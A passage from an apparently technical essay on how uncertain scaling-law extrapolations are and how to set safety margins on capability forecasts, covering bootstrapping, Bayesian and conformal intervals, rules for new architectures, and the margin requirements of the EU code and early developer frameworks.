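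The choice of formula can matter more than uncertainty about its constants. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted several published formulas to the same sets of training runs and predicted the loss of the 10% of runs with the most compute. On the largest set of language models, the typical error was about 2% of the loss with the standard formula and about 10% with another, which is 0.25 on a loss of 2.5. Even the standard formula was off by 9% to 10% on two of the five sets. These errors occurred even though all the runs in each set used the same training recipe.

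Bryant and Liu's results also show why bootstrapping, a common way of calculating intervals, can fail. Bootstrapping refits the curve to many random resamples of the training runs and sets the interval from the spread of the results. On a set of small image-recognition models, the standard formula had a typical error of 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss. Across 200 resamples, that error was almost always between 0.328 and 0.334. The refitted curves agreed closely with each other, but they were all off by about 0.33. For their own formula, Bryant and Liu instead use conformal intervals, which are based on extrapolation errors.

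Bayesian methods can allow for several curve shapes at once. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial curves, some with sudden changes of slope. Given the start of a real curve, the network predicts a range for the rest. On 192 curves from language models, it was better calibrated than the alternatives, but the mean squared difference between its stated confidence and the actual frequency was still 0.06. That is a root-mean-square gap of about 25 percentage points, so its 90% ranges could easily have contained the true value at a rate far from 90%.

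Lee and colleagues chose not to train the network to predict a break after a smooth decline, because almost anything could follow and the intervals would become uselessly wide. In one of their examples, the error falls smoothly, then rises and falls again, and the forecast made during the first fall misses the rise. Their choice is reasonable for planning experiments, but if the interval is used as a safety bound, it doesn't cover an ability that begins to improve suddenly beyond the data.

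*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested interval methods on data increasingly unlike the data used for fitting. Beyond the fitted data, methods based on decision trees kept the same prediction and interval width while the true values moved away. Gaussian process intervals widened with distance, at a rate set by a function called the kernel. With one kernel, the intervals covered every target in a naval dataset but were twice as wide as the whole range of true values. Switching to another kernel reduced coverage on that dataset to 80% but raised it from 8% to 48% on an energy dataset. The kernel that did best in validation was not the one that extrapolated well, because the fitted data contain no information about the region beyond them.

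The value of ω has the same weakness. A developer can check it only retrospectively, by fitting the curve to small or early models and seeing whether the errors for larger or later ones grow as fast as the formula predicts.

### Distances without a unit

Compute at least has a scale on which one release is twice as far away as another. No such scale exists for a new architecture or data mix. A developer could use one of four rules for these changes:

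| Rule | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the margin by a fixed number | New kinds of change scale up the existing uncertainty | The existing margin is small but the change is large |
| Add a variance for each kind of change | Future changes resemble past ones of the same kind | There are few past changes, or none |
| Weight past errors by similarity | Similar families have similar errors | Few families resemble the release |
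| State no bound until anchors exist | Someone can measure the release on a relevant task | No safe and relevant test exists |

The first rule is the easiest to check but the hardest to justify, because it applies the same multiplier to any new architecture, whether the change is replacing LSTMs with transformers or using a different activation function. Suppose the multiplier is 1.5. In the example at 1.5 tenfold steps, the margin rises from 0.92 to 1.38 and the bound from 75% to 83%. But if the developer has measured an anchor and the margin is only 0.25, the rule adds 0.12, even though a surprise from the architecture doesn't get smaller when the other errors are small.

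#### A variance for each kind of change

Under the second rule, the developer collects past cases in which a family changed its architecture, its data mix or its tokenizer. For each case, it records how much further the new family's score was from the prediction than one would expect from an ordinary new family. The variance of these extra errors goes into the formula:

variance = σ² + τ² × (1 + 1/m) + x² × ω² + architecture variance + data variance + tokenizer variance

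Suppose the extra standard deviation is 0.3 for a new architecture and 0.4 for a new data mix. At 1.5 tenfold steps, the bound rises from 75% to 78% with the new architecture alone and to 81% with both changes.

The word "extra" matters because τ already includes the differences in data and architecture among the known families, so adding the full effect of a change would count it twice. The average effect of a change belongs in the central prediction, not in the margin. Developers mostly keep changes that help, so a new architecture will more often raise scores than lower them.

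Adding the variances assumes that the effects are independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that combining several improvements over an LSTM gave a total gain of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. On family A's scale that is 0.90 instead of 1.34, so treating each change separately would have been cautious in that case. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding layers during training helped by about the same factor with and without the boundary operator, so the two gains combined almost fully.

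The main problem is that there are few past cases. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.3 estimated from five earlier changes of architecture has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.86. The bound with a new architecture could then be from 76% to 88%. The estimate is still more informative than a multiplier picked by judgment, because other people can see which cases it came from and add new ones.

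#### Weighting past families by similarity

The conformal method described earlier sets the bound from past errors, weighting all families equally. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends it to cases where the new observations have different characteristics from the old ones. It weights each past error by how many times as common its characteristics are in the new group as in the old one. If half of future releases are mixture-of-experts models but only a tenth of past families were, the error from each past mixture-of-experts family gets five times its ordinary weight.

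With the right weights, the method keeps its guarantee only if a model's characteristics relate to its score in the same way in both groups, and the developer knows the ratio of those characteristics' frequencies in the two groups. Neither condition is realistic for a truly new design. If no past family has the new architecture, its frequency in the old data is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer choose the weights and calculate how much coverage this can cost. Each past family gets a weight between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone looks at its error, and the release gets a weight of 1. For a target of 95%, the true coverage is at least

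95% − the sum of (family's weight / total weight) × (family's difference from the release)

The total includes the release's own weight. The difference is a total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the probabilities of the whole set of results would change if that family and the release traded places. A family that is interchangeable with the release has a difference of 0 and adds nothing to the loss, whatever its weight, and even a very different family adds little if its weight is small.

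Lowering the weights of past families also limits the confidence level a bound can reach. To find a 95% bound, the developer sorts the past errors and adds up their weights until they reach 95% of the total, which includes a weight of 1 for the release itself. The past families' weights must therefore sum to at least 19. Suppose that 10 of the 20 known families are interchangeable with the release and the other 10 have a difference of 0.1. If all 20 have a weight of 1, coverage can be up to 4.8 points lower than intended. Reducing the weight of each of the 10 less similar families to 0.3 lowers this possible loss to 2.1 points, but the weights then sum to only 13, so the highest possible confidence level is 13/14, or about 93%.

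Weighting can't help much with about 20 families. It becomes useful when there are many families and a good number resemble the release. Even then, nobody can measure the differences for an untested release, so the developer has to assume a difference and use the formula to calculate the resulting guarantee. If the difference could be as large as 1, the guarantee may disappear.

Higher confidence makes the shortage worse, since a 99% bound needs weights that sum to 99. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a method that avoids this limit by fitting a standard curve to the largest errors and extending it beyond the worst one observed. Its coverage is correct only under certain assumptions and as the number of observations grows very large, so twenty families are far too few to rely on it.

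#### Changes without a precedent

Some releases will differ from the fitted families in a new way, as the first reasoning models did in 2024. For such a release, the added-variance rule has no cases from which to calculate a variance, and similarity weights, if set honestly, would be close to zero, which leaves a bound of 100%. A fixed multiplier would still produce a number, but no data would support it.

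The fourth rule suits this situation best. Under it, the developer states no bound until it has measured the release, or a smaller model with the same new feature, on tasks related to the dangerous one. But measurements can't remove all the uncertainty. If the new feature changes how much a model gains from fine-tuning, the developer has to fine-tune the anchor as well. If it changes the slope, a small anchor can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design whose advantage grows with scale may look modest in small models, and could even look worse than the old one.

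A sensible policy would combine the rules. To account for more compute, the developer would use the slope term. For a kind of change with at least five or so past cases, it would add a variance, preferably from the upper part of the variance's confidence interval. For anything else, it would wait for anchors. Similarity weights could serve as a check once there are enough families.

### What official texts and developers' frameworks ask for

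The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign the code to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify the margin's size, but the margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty. The code's examples include capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

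A developer that has recorded the distance and error for each of its past predictions could use that record to justify its margin.

The code also treats a change of architecture as a reason to stop relying on earlier results. A developer may treat a model as similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment only if, among other conditions, the developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. This condition is closer to the fourth rule than to a wider margin.

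Early company frameworks quantified distance in compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that a model could not pass the dangerous level between two tests. For family A, a sixfold increase corresponds to 0.78 on the logit scale. This is almost the same as the example's margin of 0.76 for an unseen family, but Anthropic meant the buffer for its own successive models, whose offsets it could measure.

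Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version adds that the company may test more often or change its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests after effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

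The companies have since revised these frameworks, but in the early versions developers mostly used distance to decide when to test again. Effective compute can include the average benefit of a new algorithm if the developer has measured it, but it can't represent uncertainty about a design that nobody has measured. Neither these versions nor the European code has a formula that widens the margin for a new architecture, tokenizer or data mix.
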